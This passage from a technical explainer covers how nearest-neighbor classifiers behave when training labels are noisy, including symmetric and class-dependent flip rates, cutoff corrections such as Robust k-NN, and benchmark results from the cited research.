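At the same n, the best k therefore rises by a factor of 0.4^(−10/9), or about 2.8. The excess risk at the best k rises by a factor of (1 − 2ρ)^(−8/(d+4)), which is 0.4^(−8/9), or about 2.3. If the Bayes classifier errs 10% of the time, a vote that erred 11% of the time with correct labels now errs 12.3% of the time. Keeping the old k would raise the excess risk by a factor of 3.3 instead. With correct labels and the best k, the distance term is d/4 = 1.25 times the chance term. Noise multiplies the chance term by 6.25, so the sum of the two terms rises from 2.25 to 7.5 times the original chance term.

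The flip rate ρ enters the leading terms only through the product k(1 − 2ρ)². Multiplying both k and n by 1/(1 − 2ρ)² therefore returns both terms exactly to their noise-free values, in any dimension that the expansion covers. This is the same 6.25-fold increase in data as before, but it now applies to the excess risk itself and not just to a guarantee.

The loss of accuracy at a fixed n depends on the dimension. In 20 dimensions, a 30% flip rate removes about five sixths of the effective data but raises the excess risk only 1.4-fold, because excess risk falls slowly, like n^(−1/6). Recovering the lost accuracy still takes 6.25 times as many labels.

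### Simulations

Cannings and colleagues simulated two clouds of points in the plane with 30% of the labels flipped. They used the same k for correct and flipped labels, so there were no extra voters to make up for the noise. The clouds have centers at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and unit variance in each direction, which gives B₁ = 0.040. With 1,000 examples and 50 voters, chance errors should therefore add about 0.08 percentage points to the Bayes error of 7.0% when the labels are correct, and about 0.5 points when 30% are flipped. With 10,000 examples and 232 voters, the increase with flipped labels drops to about 0.1 points. These small increases are consistent with the robustness they observed.

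They later compared theory and simulation on two other distributions. The first has two equally common clouds with centers three standard deviations apart. In the second, the inputs are spread evenly over a square or cube, and η is four times the squared distance from the center in the first two coordinates, capped at 1. In two dimensions, the Bayes error is 6.68% for the first and 19.63% for the second. The vote appeared to be consistent on both, even with 30% of labels flipped.

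In five-dimensional simulations, Cannings and colleagues measured the ratio of excess risk with noisy labels to excess risk with correct labels. For a constant flip rate of 10%, the formula predicts a ratio of 1.22. The simulated ratios differed slightly from this, though they agreed more closely with the formula in some settings where the flip rate varied near the class boundary. Cannings and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap: they chose k by cross-validation rather than by the formula, the training sets were finite, and a ratio of two small numbers is hard to estimate. Because the ratio they tested was modest, the results only mildly support the formula at high flip rates.

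### Sparse regions

Noisy labels require a vote among more neighbors, and the extra neighbors are further from x. This reduces accuracy only slightly where inputs are dense, but in a sparse region even the first few neighbors may be far from x.

The density lower bound rules out such regions, but also the bell curve and every other distribution that extends to infinity. *Classification with the nearest neighbor rule in general finite dimensional spaces* (2014) uses a weaker condition called minimal mass. Each small ball around x must contain probability of at least a fixed multiple of the density at x times the ball's volume, so the density cannot drop too sharply right next to x. The paper shows that quantitative rates are impossible in general without this condition. The monograph *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) states that without minimal mass,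 even Hölder smoothness, the margin condition and thin tails together do not ensure uniform consistency, meaning one guarantee for a whole class of distributions at once. Stone's theorem still holds in these cases, but the sample size at which the vote becomes accurate can be arbitrarily large.

Using a single k for all queries is a compromise between dense and sparse regions. In *Minimax Rate Optimal Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification and Regression*, Zhao and Lai (2019) quantify the resulting loss of accuracy and propose a rule that adapts k to each query. The rule counts the training points within a fixed radius of the query, raises that count to the power 4/(d + 4), multiplies by a constant, rounds down, and adds one. Queries in denser regions therefore get more voters. In the expansion of Cannings and colleagues, the best k grows with n by the same exponent, which Zhao and Lai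 apply to the local number of examples.

When inputs follow an exponential distribution on the line, the squared error in estimating a smooth η falls as n^(−1/2) with the best single k and as n^(−0.8) with their rule. The gain is smaller for classification, because a poor estimate often still gives the right class. For these inputs with α = 1, their theorems give exponents of 1/2 for the best single k and 4/7 for their rule. When inputs have a bell-shaped distribution in three or more dimensions, the best single k attains the optimal rate under their assumptions. Adapting k to the density therefore improves the classification rate only when the dimension is low or the tails are heavy.

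### High dimension

In high dimensions, almost every region is sparse. Suppose a million examples are spread evenly over a unit cube, and a point's 100 nearest neighbors fill a smaller cube. The smaller cube has 1/10,000 of the volume. Its side is 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.40 in ten, and 0.99 in a thousand. In a thousand dimensions, the "neighbors" therefore come from nearly the whole range of every coordinate.

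With β = 1 and α = 1, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's bound on the excess risk falls like n^(−2/(d+2)), so halving the bound takes 2^((d+2)/2) times as many examples. This is 11 times as many in five dimensions, 64 times in ten, and about two quadrillion times in a hundred. A 6.25-fold increase to offset label noise is small in comparison.

This problem is often less severe for real data because they do not fill the space. For example, photographs of one object from every direction vary in only two angles, even if each has a million pixels. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, defines the dimension near x by how quickly the probability in a ball around x falls as the ball shrinks. The local dimension is d if shrinking the radius to a fraction ε of its original length leaves at least a share ε^d/C of the ball's probability, for some constant C. This definition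 covers curved surfaces inside a larger space, vectors with at most d nonzero coordinates, and mixtures of several such pieces. A curve that winds through the whole space still counts as one-dimensional at a small enough scale.

Kpotufe proves that, for a regression function with limited slope, the squared error of the neighbor average at x can fall like n^(−2/(2+d)), up to logarithmic factors, where d is the local dimension rather than the number of coordinates. No method can do better in general for data of that dimension. The vote also doesn't require an estimate of d. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) attributes this to the distance to the kth neighbor, which is about (k/n)^(1/d) whatever the shape of the set the inputs lie on.

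Kpotufe chooses k at each query by finding where a multiple of 1/k is about equal to the squared distance to the kth neighbor. Like Zhao and Lai's rule, this one uses only the inputs, not the labels, so neither rule adjusts k for label noise. The user has to raise the rule's constant to include the extra neighbors that noise requires.

These results describe what happens for very large n. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves a rate that depends on the intrinsic dimension and holds at all inputs at once, but only when k is at least 256·D·log²(4/δ)·log n, where D is the number of coordinates. With D = 1,024, δ = 0.05 and a million examples, k would have to be at least about 70 million neighbors, far more than the number of examples.

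### Letting the labels choose k

*An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rule in which the number of neighbors does depend on their labels. The rule adds neighbors one at a time until the majority is too large to be due to chance, then returns the majority label. With labels coded as −1 and +1, the average label must differ from zero by more than a multiple of √((log n)/k). If no k meets this condition, the rule returns "don't know". It stops after a few neighbors near a clear-cut input and continues for longer where class overlap or wrong records make the labels mixed.

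Their analysis assigns each input x an advantage, which is the largest value of pγ² over all balls around x in which the average label has the right sign, provided that it also has the right sign in every smaller ball. Here p is the ball's probability and γ is the size of its average label. The rule is right at x with high probability once n exceeds a constant times 1/advantage, up to a logarithmic factor. For the evenly spread students, 1/advantage is about 26 for someone who studies 15 hours and about 3,800 for someone who studies 11, whose chance of passing is 0.524. In every ball centered at 15 hours, passes outnumber fails on average, and the ball that holds all the students gives the largest pγ². In balls centered at 11 hours, fails outnumber passes on average once the ball extends about 8 hours to either side, so only smaller balls qualify.

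Symmetric noise multiplies γ by 1 − 2ρ and leaves p unchanged, so it multiplies the advantage by (1 − 2ρ)². With 30% of the labels flipped, the two numbers rise to about 160 and 24,000. Both rise by the same factor, but the absolute increase is much greater near the boundary.

Balsubramani and colleagues tested the adaptive rule on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with several levels of random label noise. For the ordinary vote, the best k rose with the noise level, and too small a k severely reduced accuracy. The adaptive rule, with one fixed setting, did almost as well at each noise level as the ordinary vote with the best k for that level. This is useful because the user rarely knows the noise level.

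### Tuning k when the validation labels are noisy too

The usual way to pick k is to try several values and keep the one with the fewest errors on held-out examples. If the held-out labels are also noisy, the measured error rates are too high, but under symmetric noise better classifiers still have lower measured error, so the same k is chosen. Cannings and colleagues conclude that the procedure needs no modification, and the user doesn't have to know ρ. In their simulations, they predicted each noisy training label from the other examples and picked the k with the fewest disagreements.

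Noisy validation labels make the comparison less precise. When ρ = 0.3, a one-point difference in accuracy between two values of k appears as 0.4 points, while the random variation in the difference stays about the same. Detecting the difference therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many validation labels, the same factor as for training. The procedure also relies on the errors being independent and equally frequent everywhere. If neighboring labels tend to be wrong together, for example, a small k can look better than it is because its predictions copy the errors.

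### Tests on features of a pretrained model

In *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues (2025) ran neighbor votes on representations from DINOv2, a 2023 image model that learned without labels and turns each image into a vector of 1,024 numbers. With correct training labels, their method classified 99.4% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With vectors of the same length from another pretrained model, a masked autoencoder, it reached only 83.0%. Accuracy evidently depends much less on the number of coordinates than on whether the representation places images of the same class close together.

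Their method, WANN, first gives each training label a weight. It finds the smallest odd k from 11 to 51 at which a vote of the example's k nearest neighbors, excluding the example itself, matches the recorded label. The weight is 1/k, or 1/51 if no k works. To classify a new image, WANN uses the k of the nearest training example and weights each neighbor's vote by that neighbor's own weight. Di Salvo and colleagues also ran the procedure without the weights, which is closer to the plain vote in the theory.

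The cleanest test of symmetric noise is BreastMNIST, a set of medical images with two classes and only 546 training examples. By the factor 1/(1 − 2ρ)², flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40% should make these labels worth about 197, 87 and 22 correct ones. The accuracy of the unweighted vote was:

| Flip rate | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unweighted adaptive vote | 76.9% | 74.6% | 69.6% | 63.1% |
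| Weighted vote (WANN) | 75.0% | 74.2% | 72.7% | 65.6% |
| Linear layer, standard training | 68.7% | 56.7% | 55.4% | 52.2% |

The decline was slow at first and then steep, as the calculation would suggest. The weights helped at high noise but slightly reduced accuracy when the labels were correct.

On CIFAR-10, Di Salvo and colleagues replaced 60% of the labels with random other classes. With ten classes, this noise multiplies the number of labels needed by about 4.2 at an input where two classes are almost equally likely. It shrinks the gap between the two classes' probabilities to a third of its size, which alone would require nine times as many labels. But it also sends many votes to the other eight classes, which cuts the variance of the difference between the two leading counts to 47% of its value without noise. In the experiment, the unweighted vote had an error rate of 2.6% with 50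 correct labels per class and 4.2% with 100 noisy ones. Doubling the number of labels did not make up for the noise, as the calculation predicts. This is a rough check, because a vote among 51 neighbors must include other classes when each class has only 50 examples.

They also compared fixed values of k on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes. Using 11 neighbors generally worked better at low noise and using 51 worked better at high noise, so the best k increased with the noise, as it had on MNIST.

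The vote also remained accurate when the wrong labels were human mistakes, which are not random flips. For one version of CIFAR-10, people labeled every image three times, and the training set used a wrong label wherever at least one of the three was wrong, which made about 40% of its labels incorrect. The unweighted vote still reached 95.3% accuracy and the weighted vote 97.2%. A linear layer trained on the same representations, with a loss function designed for noisy labels, reached 98.3%.

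## What happens when one class is mislabeled more often than the other?

When one class is mislabeled more often than the other, a neighbor vote can settle on the wrong class at some inputs, and more data makes the error at those inputs more likely. When both classes are mislabeled at the same rate, the vote needs more data than it would with clean labels but still approaches the Bayes classifier.

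Unequal mislabeling rates are common. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) describes a detector that has to tell neutrons from gamma rays. A gamma-ray source supplies nearly pure examples, but materials that emit neutrons also emit gamma rays, so close to half of the examples labeled as neutrons can be gamma rays.

Suppose that the flip rates are constant within each class. The formula for the noisy regression function then simplifies to

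η̃(x) = η(x)(1 − ρ1) + (1 − η(x))ρ0 = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)·η(x) + ρ0.

Assume also that ρ0 + ρ1 < 1, which means that a true 1 is more likely than a true 0 to end up recorded as 1. As η goes from 0 to 1, η̃ then rises in a straight line from ρ0 to 1 − ρ1. It crosses 1/2 where

η = (1/2 − ρ0)/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1).

With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.3, the crossing point is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. When η is between 1/2 and 2/3, the true label is usually 1 but the recorded label is usually 0. These inputs make up the disagreement region, and a consistent vote misclassifies all of them in the limit.

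For a student who studies 15 hours, η = 0.6 and η̃ = 0.46. A single neighbor who studied equally long has a recorded pass 46% of the time. The majority of 101 such records is a pass 21% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 less than 1% of the time. The table shows where the vote ends up with unlimited data, for students spread evenly between 0 and 40 hours:

| ρ0 | ρ1 | η̃ crosses 1/2 at η = | Students the vote gets wrong | Error rate |
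| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | none | 30.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 10 to 13.3 hours | 31.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 10 to 20 hours | 35.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 10 to 40 hours | 59.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 5 to 10 hours | 32.5% |

With mislabeling rates of 0.1 and 0.3, about 22% of all records are mislabeled. The same number of errors spread equally over both classes would not raise the limiting error rate. With rates of 0.1 and 0.4, the vote predicts a fail for everyone and is wrong more often than a coin toss.

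The crossing point is |ρ1 − ρ0|/(2(1 − ρ0 − ρ1)) away from 1/2. The disagreement region therefore exists only when the two rates differ, and for a given difference it is wider when the rates are higher. For example, ρ0 = 0.3 and ρ1 = 0.4 move the crossing point to 2/3, the same place as ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.3, even though the gap between the rates is half as large.

### When the damage is zero, and when a whole class disappears

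If the true classes do not overlap, η is 0 or 1 at every input, so η̃ is either ρ0 or 1 − ρ1. If both rates are below 1/2, both values are on the correct side of 1/2, and the disagreement region is empty however much the rates differ. The region is also empty when the classes overlap, as long as no input has an η between 1/2 and the crossing point.

If ρ1 exceeds 1/2, then η̃ is below 1/2 even where η = 1, and in the limit the vote never predicts class 1. Suppose recipients report only 40% of their spam and never report mail they wanted, so that every message recorded as spam is spam. Even where every message is spam, 60% have no report, so the vote lets all of them through.

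Gao and colleagues bound the error rate for finite data in their Theorem 1. It again assumes inputs in the unit cube in d dimensions and a slope of η of at most S. Let A_Δ be the set of inputs, apart from those with η = 1/2, at which η̃ fails to clear 1/2 on the correct side by at least Δ. The expected error rate on true labels is at most

L* + P(X ∈ A_Δ) + 1/√k + 2·((1 − ρ0 − ρ1)S/√d)^(d/(1+d))·(k/n)^(1/(1+d)),

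where Δ is the larger of √((log k)/k) and a multiple of (k/n)^(1/(1+d)). If k grows and k/n shrinks to zero, Δ and the last two terms vanish, which leaves L* plus the probability of the disagreement region. For the students with rates of 0.1 and 0.3, this gives 55.6%, far above the actual limit of 35.3%. The theorem charges a full error for every query in the region, whereas a wrong prediction there raises the chance of an error by at most a third.

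Neighbor votes share this problem with any learning algorithm that is consistent when training and test labels come from the same distribution (Reeve and Kabán, Theorem 5.1). If such an algorithm trains on noisy labels and the disagreement region has positive probability, its excess risk on true labels does not go to zero, for the same reason as with the vote.

Their example has inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.3. The regression function rises from 0 to 7/12, stays there for a third of the inputs, and then rises to 1. On the flat stretch η̃ = 0.45, so the vote predicts 0 although the true label is more often 1. The disagreement region also includes part of each slope and covers 4/9 of the inputs in total. It adds 7.4 percentage points to the error rate, no matter how many examples the learner sees.

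### Moving the cutoff

The noise has not destroyed the information in the votes. Since η̃ rises with η, a larger share of 1-votes still points to a larger η, and only the cutoff of 1/2 is wrong. Subtracting a different number from η̃ gives

η̃(x) − (1 + ρ0 − ρ1)/2 = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)(η(x) − 1/2).

Comparing the share of 1-votes with (1 + ρ0 − ρ1)/2 therefore recovers the Bayes classifier. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, the cutoff is 0.4, so the students who study 15 hours, at η̃ = 0.46, are again classified correctly. In the spam example, the cutoff is 0.2. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) credits this cutoff to a 2013 paper by Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues. Gao and colleagues prove (Theorem 4) that a vote with the corrected cutoff is consistent if the rates are known.

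Even after the correction, the distance from the cutoff is 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 times the true margin. Mislabeling rates of 0.1 and 0.3 therefore shrink it as much as symmetric noise of 20% would, and in either case the vote needs roughly 2.8 times as many labels as it would without noise.

In practice the rates are usually unknown. Gao and colleagues' method, Robust k-NN, estimates them from the votes themselves:

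1. At each training example, average the recorded labels of the example and its k′ nearest neighbors. This estimates η̃ there.
2. Take the smallest of these averages as the estimate of ρ0, and one minus the largest as the estimate of ρ1.
3. For a new input, find the share of 1-votes among its k nearest neighbors, and predict 1 if it reaches the cutoff computed from the two estimates.

Step 2 works if some inputs are clear-cut. Where every true label is 0, every recorded 1 is an error, so the share of recorded 1s, η̃, is ρ0. Where every true label is 1, η̃ is 1 − ρ1. For all inputs, η̃ lies between these two values.

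The procedure amounts to setting the cutoff at the midpoint between the smallest and largest averages. The smallest average is the estimate of ρ0 and the largest is one minus the estimate of ρ1, so their midpoint is (1 + ρ0 − ρ1)/2. Because this depends only on the difference between ρ0 and ρ1, equal errors in the two estimates cancel.

### How Robust k-NN did on benchmarks

Gao and colleagues first checked the theory on 8,000 artificial training examples in a square. With unequal flip rates, the error of Robust k-NN approached the Bayes error as k grew, but the error of the ordinary vote did not.

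They then used 20 standard datasets with between 270 and 78,823 examples, turned into two-class problems where necessary. They flipped training labels at three pairs of rates and chose both k and k′ by cross-validation. Counting statistically significant differences in accuracy over 40 runs, Robust k-NN compared with the ordinary vote as follows:

| Flip rates of the two classes | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
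| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% and 20% | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| 30% and 10% | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| 40% and 40% | 4 | 12 | 4 |

The gains are larger when the two rates differ more, as the theory predicts. When the rates are equal, there is nothing to correct, and the estimates only add random error. The sizes of the gains also fit the theory. At rates of 30% and 10%, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 77.2% on the splice dataset and from 80.3% to 87.1% on a heart disease dataset, but only from 98.9% to 99.1% on pendigits, a set of handwritten digits whose classes hardly overlap.

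The comparison also included six other methods for noisy labels. The closest competitor was a support vector machine corrected for unequal flip rates. Support vector machines separate the classes with a boundary that leaves a wide gap between them. Robust k-NN did better in 28 cases and worse in 7, even though the experimenters gave the support vector machine the true flip rates.

The estimated rates were often far off. On usps, another set of digits, true rates of 30% and 10% produced average estimates of 8.3% and 0.0%, which move the cutoff by about 0.04 instead of 0.10. With the running example's rates, the adjusted vote switches classes at η = 0.60, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary vote and 0.50 for the Bayes classifier. This partial correction loses little accuracy on usps, where few inputs have η between 0.50 and 0.60.

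### Why the rates need inputs whose class is nearly certain

Suppose that a learner has unlimited data and knows η̃ exactly, and that η̃ ranges from 0.1 to 0.7. Many pairs of flip rates are compatible with this, including these four:

| ρ0 | ρ1 | Range of η | Correct cutoff for the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.14 to 1 | 0.35 |
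| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 to 1 | 0.40 |

All four cases produce the same distribution of inputs and recorded labels. At an input where η̃ = 0.45, the right prediction is 0 in the first two cases and 1 in the last two. In general, any pair of rates fits the data if ρ0 is at most the minimum of η̃ and ρ1 is at most one minus the maximum of η̃.

Blanchard and colleagues resolve the ambiguity with a condition they call mutual irreducibility, which requires that neither class's inputs are a mixture of the other class's inputs and something else. If class 0 were such a mixture, part of it would look exactly like class 1, and no data could show whether those examples were true 0s or mislabeled 1s. Menon and colleagues showed that the condition holds exactly when η comes arbitrarily close to 0 at some inputs and to 1 at others. Only the last row of the table satisfies it.

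Other assumptions could also pick out one solution, but Blanchard and colleagues prove that only the mutually irreducible solution meets four requirements for a procedure that recovers true class distributions from noisy ones. The procedure must work for any two distinct noisy distributions and treat the classes symmetrically. Its noise estimate must not jump when the actual noise changes slightly. If a little noise is added to distributions it considers clean, it must still recover those distributions. A learner who assumes a particular shape for the classes, such as a bell curve, gives up the first property and may arrive at a different solution.

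The solution also assumes the largest amount of label noise that the data allow, so Robust k-NN treats real uncertainty as recording error wherever possible. In the student example, the chance of passing is only 0.8 even at 40 hours, so η ranges from 0 to 0.8 and the midpoint of the votes corresponds to η = 0.4. With unlimited data, Robust k-NN therefore predicts a pass from 6.7 hours upward, whatever the flip rates are, and loses 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. The ordinary vote loses 4.7 points when the flip rates are 0.1 and 0.3, so the correction helps there, but it reduces accuracy when every record is correct, because the ordinary vote then loses nothing.

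The classifier's cutoff is right as long as the smallest and largest values of η average 1/2. For example, if η ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the estimates of both flip rates are too high, but the errors cancel in the cutoff.

Small details can determine whether the condition holds. Blanchard and colleagues consider inputs on a line, with a bell curve for each class. If the curves have different centers and equal widths, the condition holds because each class's probability approaches 100% in one tail. If one curve is wider, that class dominates in both tails, and the narrower class's probability stays below a limit short of 100%. For example, if two equally common classes have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and their centers are 2 apart, the wider class has a probability of at least 20% at every input. This minimum drops to 3.4% at a distance of 4 and 0.1% at a distance of 6, so the violation hardly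 matters for well-separated classes.

### How quickly the repaired vote learns

Mutual irreducibility makes the noise rates identifiable, but it does not limit how much data is needed to estimate them. If η comes close to 1 only in a tiny part of the input space, a learner may need arbitrarily many examples before it sees one from that part.

In their Theorem 4.3, Reeve and Kabán rule this out with the measure-smoothness condition, which limits how much η can change over a given share of the population. If η = 1 at some input, then η is at least 1 − ωp^λ throughout the ball around it that holds a share p of the population. Nearly certain inputs are therefore never too rare. Under this condition, mutual irreducibility and the margin condition, the excess risk of Robust k-NN with a suitable k is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

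C·(1/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1))^(α+1)·((log(n/δ))/n)^(λ(α+1)/(2λ+1)) + δ,

for some constant C. Apart from the logarithm, this is the rate for correct labels. Not knowing the flip rates therefore hardly slows learning down.

The proof shows that finding the maximum of η̃ is almost as easy as estimating η̃ at a single input. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest vote share among the training examples differs from the true maximum by at most

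√(log(6n/δ)/(2k)) + 2ω̃(2k/n)^λ,

where ω̃ = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)ω is the smoothness constant of η̃. These are the same chance and distance errors as before. The logarithm of n appears because the estimate has to be accurate at all n training examples at once, or else one lucky neighborhood could set the maximum. For a million students with rates of 0.1 and 0.3, 5,000 voters and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.09. That is nearly as large as ρ0 itself, so the guarantee becomes useful only for very large datasets.

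### When certainty exists only in sparse regions

Measure-smoothness forces η to change slowly where inputs are rare, and many ordinary distributions violate it. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (Reeve and Kabán, 2019) drops this requirement. It keeps Hölder smoothness with exponent β and the margin condition with exponent α, and adds two exponents, γ and τ, for the sparse regions. The share of inputs where the density is below ε is at most a multiple of ε^γ. Among inputs where the density is above ε, η comes within a multiple of ε^τ of both 0 and 1. A small τ means near certainty occurs only where there are very few examples.

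Their Theorem 1 shows that no method can guarantee an excess risk that falls faster than n to the power −r, where r is the smaller of

β(α + 1)/(2β + d + αβ/γ) and β(α + 1)/(2β + d + β/τ).

The first expression is the rate for the same problem with correct labels. The second comes from the difficulty of estimating the flip rates, and is smaller when τα < γ. In that case, not knowing the flip rates slows the convergence rate instead of just increasing the constant.

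In one of the paper's examples, the inputs lie on the line with density e^(−|x|)/2, η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−τx)), and α, β, γ and d are all 1. If τ is at least 1, r is 1/2, and halving the guaranteed excess risk takes four times as many training examples. If τ is 1/4, η approaches 0 and 1 so slowly that r falls to 2/7, and halving the guaranteed excess risk takes about 11 times as many.

The proof constructs two situations that a learner can hardly tell apart but that require different predictions. There are four possible inputs, a, b, c and d, and only true 1s get flipped. In this version ρ1 is 0.10 in the first situation and 0.19 in the second:

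| Input | How common | η, first | η, second | η̃, first | η̃, second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | very rare | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| b | a third of inputs | 0.90 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| c | uncommon | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.426 | 0.426 |
| d | the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right prediction at c is 0 in the first situation and 1 in the second, but the recorded labels at b, c and d have the same distribution in both. At b, for example, 81% of the recorded labels are 1, either because a tenth of the true labels are 0 or because all the true labels are 1 and the flip rate is higher. A learner can tell the two situations apart only from the labels at a, and it needs a hundred or more of them to distinguish 0.90 from 0.81. If a makes up one in 100,000 inputs, the learner needs at least ten million examples.

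Reeve and Kabán let the difference between the two situations shrink as n grows, and make a as rare as the assumptions permit, so that the evidence at a is never enough to tell the situations apart. The smaller τ is, the rarer a can be. A learner then has to guess the label at c, and the error from wrong guesses gives the second expression for r. The argument concerns the information in the data, so it applies to every method, not only to neighbor votes.

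They also give an algorithm that reaches this rate up to logarithms. It differs from Robust k-NN mainly in how it finds the extremes.

### Extremes read from few votes

The maximum of many noisy averages tends to be too high, and the minimum too low. Take a region where every true label is 0 and ρ0 = 0.1, and let k′ be 20, the smallest value that Gao and colleagues recommend. Each average then includes 21 labels, which are all 0 with probability 0.9²¹, or 11%. Any sizable dataset will contain such a group, so the estimate of ρ0 will be zero. With a flip rate of 0.3, about one group in 1,800 has no flipped labels.

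This explains the estimates on usps, and why estimates were often worse on larger datasets. When the true rates were 30% and 10%, the average estimates were 25.8% and 3.9% on the heart disease data, which has 270 examples, and 9.5% and 0.0% on pendigits, which has 10,992. Larger datasets have more groups, and so more extreme ones. When both true rates were 40%, the usps estimates were 11.7% and 11.2%. Both are far too low, but the errors cancel, so the cutoff is almost exactly right.

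The algorithm from Reeve and Kabán's second paper subtracts a safety allowance from each average before taking the maximum. The average of η̃ over a group of k neighbors can't exceed the true maximum of η̃, so only chance can push the group's vote share above it. After subtracting √(log(4n/δ)/k), it is unlikely that any group of any size still exceeds that maximum. Large groups lose less than small ones, so a high share from a few votes no longer decides the estimate. But the allowance is conservative. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is 0.37 for 100 neighbors and still 0.12 for 1,000.

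### Rare classes

Large groups of neighbors don't work when one class is rare. Suppose 20 of 2,000 training examples belong to class 1 and form one tight cluster, and 10% of all labels flip regardless of class. An ordinary vote of 20 neighbors handles this well without correction. Robust k-NN with k′ = 100 does much worse. Even at the center of the cluster, 80 of the 100 neighbors belong to class 0, so the largest average label is only about 0.26. The smallest is about 0.02, which puts the cutoff near 0.14. The classifier then predicts 1 whenever at least three of 20 neighbors are labeled 1, which happens for a typical class 0 input about 32% of the time. A smaller k′ would fit inside the cluster, but the largest and smallest averages would then depend mostly on chance.

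For rare classes, Menon and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no flip rates. The balanced error is the average of the error rates in the two classes, so each class counts equally however rare it is. Let a be the share of wrong labels among the recorded 1s, and b the share among the recorded 0s. For any classifier,

balanced error on noisy labels = (1 − a − b)·(balanced error on true labels) + (a + b)/2.

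The classifier with the lowest balanced error on noisy labels therefore also has the lowest on true labels. A neighbor vote finds it by predicting 1 wherever the share of neighbors labeled 1 exceeds the share labeled 1 in the whole dataset. Similarly, the classifier with the highest area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it ranks class 1 inputs above class 0 inputs, is the same for noisy and true labels because the noise doesn't change the ranking.

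This solves a different problem, though. If 1% of inputs belong to class 1, the rule predicts 1 wherever η exceeds 0.01. That suits a screening test in which a missed case is about a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, but it produces far more errors overall. Menon and colleagues also show that the balanced error is essentially the only measure for which a cutoff based on the recorded labels alone always works. Minimizing the ordinary error rate requires knowing or estimating the flip rates.

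### Tuning on noisy labels

When the two classes are mislabeled at different rates, a validation set with noisy labels can favor the worse classifier. For the students with rates of 0.1 and 0.3, moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the error rate on true labels by 4.7 percentage points. But it also raises disagreement with the recorded labels by 2.2 points, so anyone who checks the new cutoff against records from the same office will reject it.

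Reeve and Kabán point out that a learner therefore can't tune k by the error rate on held-out data. Their algorithm uses Oleg Lepski's method instead. For each query, it increases k step by step and computes a confidence interval for the vote share at each step. It stops once the intervals no longer share a point, because the more distant neighbors must then be distorting the average. This compares the votes only with each other, so it doesn't matter that the labels favor one class.

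### Flip rates that vary within a class

Robust k-NN measures the flip rates at the clearest inputs and applies them near the class boundary, where the cutoff matters. This works only if the rates are the same in both places. Suppose the rates are 0.1 and 0.3 at the clearest inputs but 0.2 for both classes near the boundary. The ordinary vote is then correct near the boundary, because the noise there is symmetric. But robust k-NN moves the cutoff to 0.4, which corresponds to η = 1/3 under the local rates, so it misclassifies the nearby inputs with η between 1/3 and 1/2.

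The opposite case, where labels are noisy only near the boundary, is at least as plausible, because ambiguous examples are easier to mislabel. If the labels are perfect at clear-cut inputs and the two classes' mislabeling rates are 0.1 and 0.3 near the boundary, the extremes of η̃ are still 0 and 1. Robust k-NN then estimates both noise rates as zero, leaves the cutoff at 1/2, and makes the same mistakes as the ordinary vote.

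## What can be recovered when the error rate varies from input to input?

Most labelers make more mistakes on some inputs than on others, so no single pair of flip rates describes the noise. What a neighbor vote recovers depends on both how many mistakes there are and where they fall.

Suppose first that the two classes do not overlap, so every input has exactly one correct label. Let a(x) be the probability that the recorded label at x is correct. As the data grow without limit, the neighbors that vote on x get closer to it, and the share of them with the correct label tends to a(x). In the limit, the vote is right where a(x) is above 1/2 and wrong where it is below. The vote's accuracy is therefore the share of inputs at which a(x) exceeds 1/2, whereas the labels' accuracy is the average of a(x).

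These two numbers can be far apart. Take a spam filter that labels mail in English and Finnish, half of each, and is right 75% of the time overall:

| Where the filter errs | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the limiting vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random, on 25% of messages in either language | 75% | 100% |
| On every message of certain kinds, which make up a quarter of the mail | 75% | 75% |
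| Never in English, and slightly more than half the time in Finnish | just under 75% | 50% |

The language is part of the input, so the nearest neighbors of a Finnish message are also Finnish. In the last row, the Finnish labels are right almost half the time, but a vote among them is never right.

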